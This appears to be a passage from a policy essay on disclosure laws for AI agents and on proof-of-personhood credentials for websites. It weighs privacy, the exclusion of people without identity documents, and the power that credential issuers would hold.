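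Some laws already require AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but these laws protect people who might be deceived and do little to help a website identify a visitor.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date. It did give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet another Article 50 duty, marking synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form.

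A natural person is a human being. If Ana's agent writes to a clerk at the rail company, the clerk should learn that an AI is writing. If the agent only fills in the booking form and software handles the order, the agent has not interacted directly with any human at the company, so the duty does not seem to apply. Nor does it seem to apply when two agents negotiate with each other, although it could once one of them addresses the other's principal.

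California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower in most respects. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive that person about the content of a communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law would not have covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police even in California, because the tip concerned neither a sale nor a vote.

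California's definition of a person includes companies, so a website's owner could count as the party deceived. It is less clear whether a bot that fills in an automated form is communicating with the owner at all. But Ana's agent would probably not break this law by buying a ticket at the listed price, because it deceives nobody about the content of the deal. If the other party is an agent, the question is again whether a person or company behind it was the target of deception.

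Neither law requires the agent to name Ana or its provider. The agent could comply by telling the clerk "I am an AI system," and the rail company would still not know whom to call. Adler and colleagues make the same point about American disclosure rules, which cover the use of a bot but not the identity of its user.

### Privacy

People can now read a timetable or a newspaper without proving anything about themselves. Once proof of personhood takes only one tap, sites may demand it for things that never needed it. Sites that want more identification will ask for it, since Trusted Agent Delegation lets them choose the level and they have an interest in knowing their customers. At the highest level, the identifier is the same on every site, which per-site pseudonyms are supposed to prevent.

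Even a perfect proof hides only the credential. Sites can still recognise Ana's browser, and a dishonest site could ask her to photograph her passport, supposedly to renew the credential. An issuer and a site can also compare times to link a token to its holder. If the issuer gives out only one token between two and three in the morning and the site receives a token a minute later, they can guess whose it is.

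Adler and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse, because if sites cannot tell people from software, many will demand identity documents. An anonymous credential would be much better than that. This is a good argument for replacing existing checks, but it doesn't justify adding new ones. Much therefore depends on whether law or custom limits when a site may ask for a credential. Adler and colleagues ask whether governments should restrict demands for a personhood credential where they already restrict demands for ID.

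### Exclusion

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may lose their papers, and a hostile government may refuse to issue any. People with passports can also be shut out. A blogger at ai.rud.is (2026) warns that PACT would break archives, security research, feed readers, alternative browsers and Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, because they send legitimate traffic but have no relationship with an issuer.

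Defenders can point out that different issuers could accept different evidence, so someone without a passport could use her fingerprints or have friends vouch for her. Credentials may also help people whom other checks exclude. Adler and colleagues describe a man whom companies mistake for a scammer because he speaks through an AI voice after an illness. A credential would let him show that he is a real person.

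They also suggest keeping credentials optional and using them only for extra features. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that honest people will verify their agents voluntarily and that sites will then grow suspicious of agents whose owners do not. If that prediction is right, going without a credential puts people at a disadvantage even though nobody requires one. Cloudflare's approach to identifying agents shows how this could happen. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* quotes the company's view that unidentified visitors are not inherently untrustworthy, but "need to prove themselves more". A refugee without papers may be unable to provide that extra proof. A rail company that uses these schemes should therefore keep another way to buy a ticket, even if it is slower.

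### The power of issuers

An issuer decides who counts as a person on every site that relies on it. It can deny a dissident a credential or invent people by issuing credentials to itself. The blogger at ai.rud.is sees PACT as another trust oligopoly because its backers already run the main browsers and much of the network in front of websites. He also expects a market in farmed tokens, which the companies would try to suppress by checking users' hardware. Google dropped a similar 2023 proposal, Web Environment Integrity, after critics protested that it would let sites refuse browsers they did not approve of.

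Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* responds that anyone can implement the standards it builds on, and that site owners choose their own identity providers. Open standards make it easier to leave a bad issuer. But as with Web Bot Auth, they do not determine how large sites will behave, and a credential that few sites accept is of little use to its holder. The objection remains serious while PACT's issuers are unnamed, because nobody can yet say who would hold this power or who could appeal against it.

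Having several issuers reduces the harm when one of them refuses somebody, but it also makes a site more vulnerable to fraud, because a single corrupt or careless issuer can supply an attacker with credentials for as many invented people as he wants. If the rail company accepts ten issuers and only nine are scrupulous, an attacker can use the tenth to get around the limit of one discounted ticket per person. Audits and public records of how many credentials each issuer has given out would make it easy to spot an issuer with more holders than its country has inhabitants, but an issuer that invented only a few thousand people would be much harder to catch.
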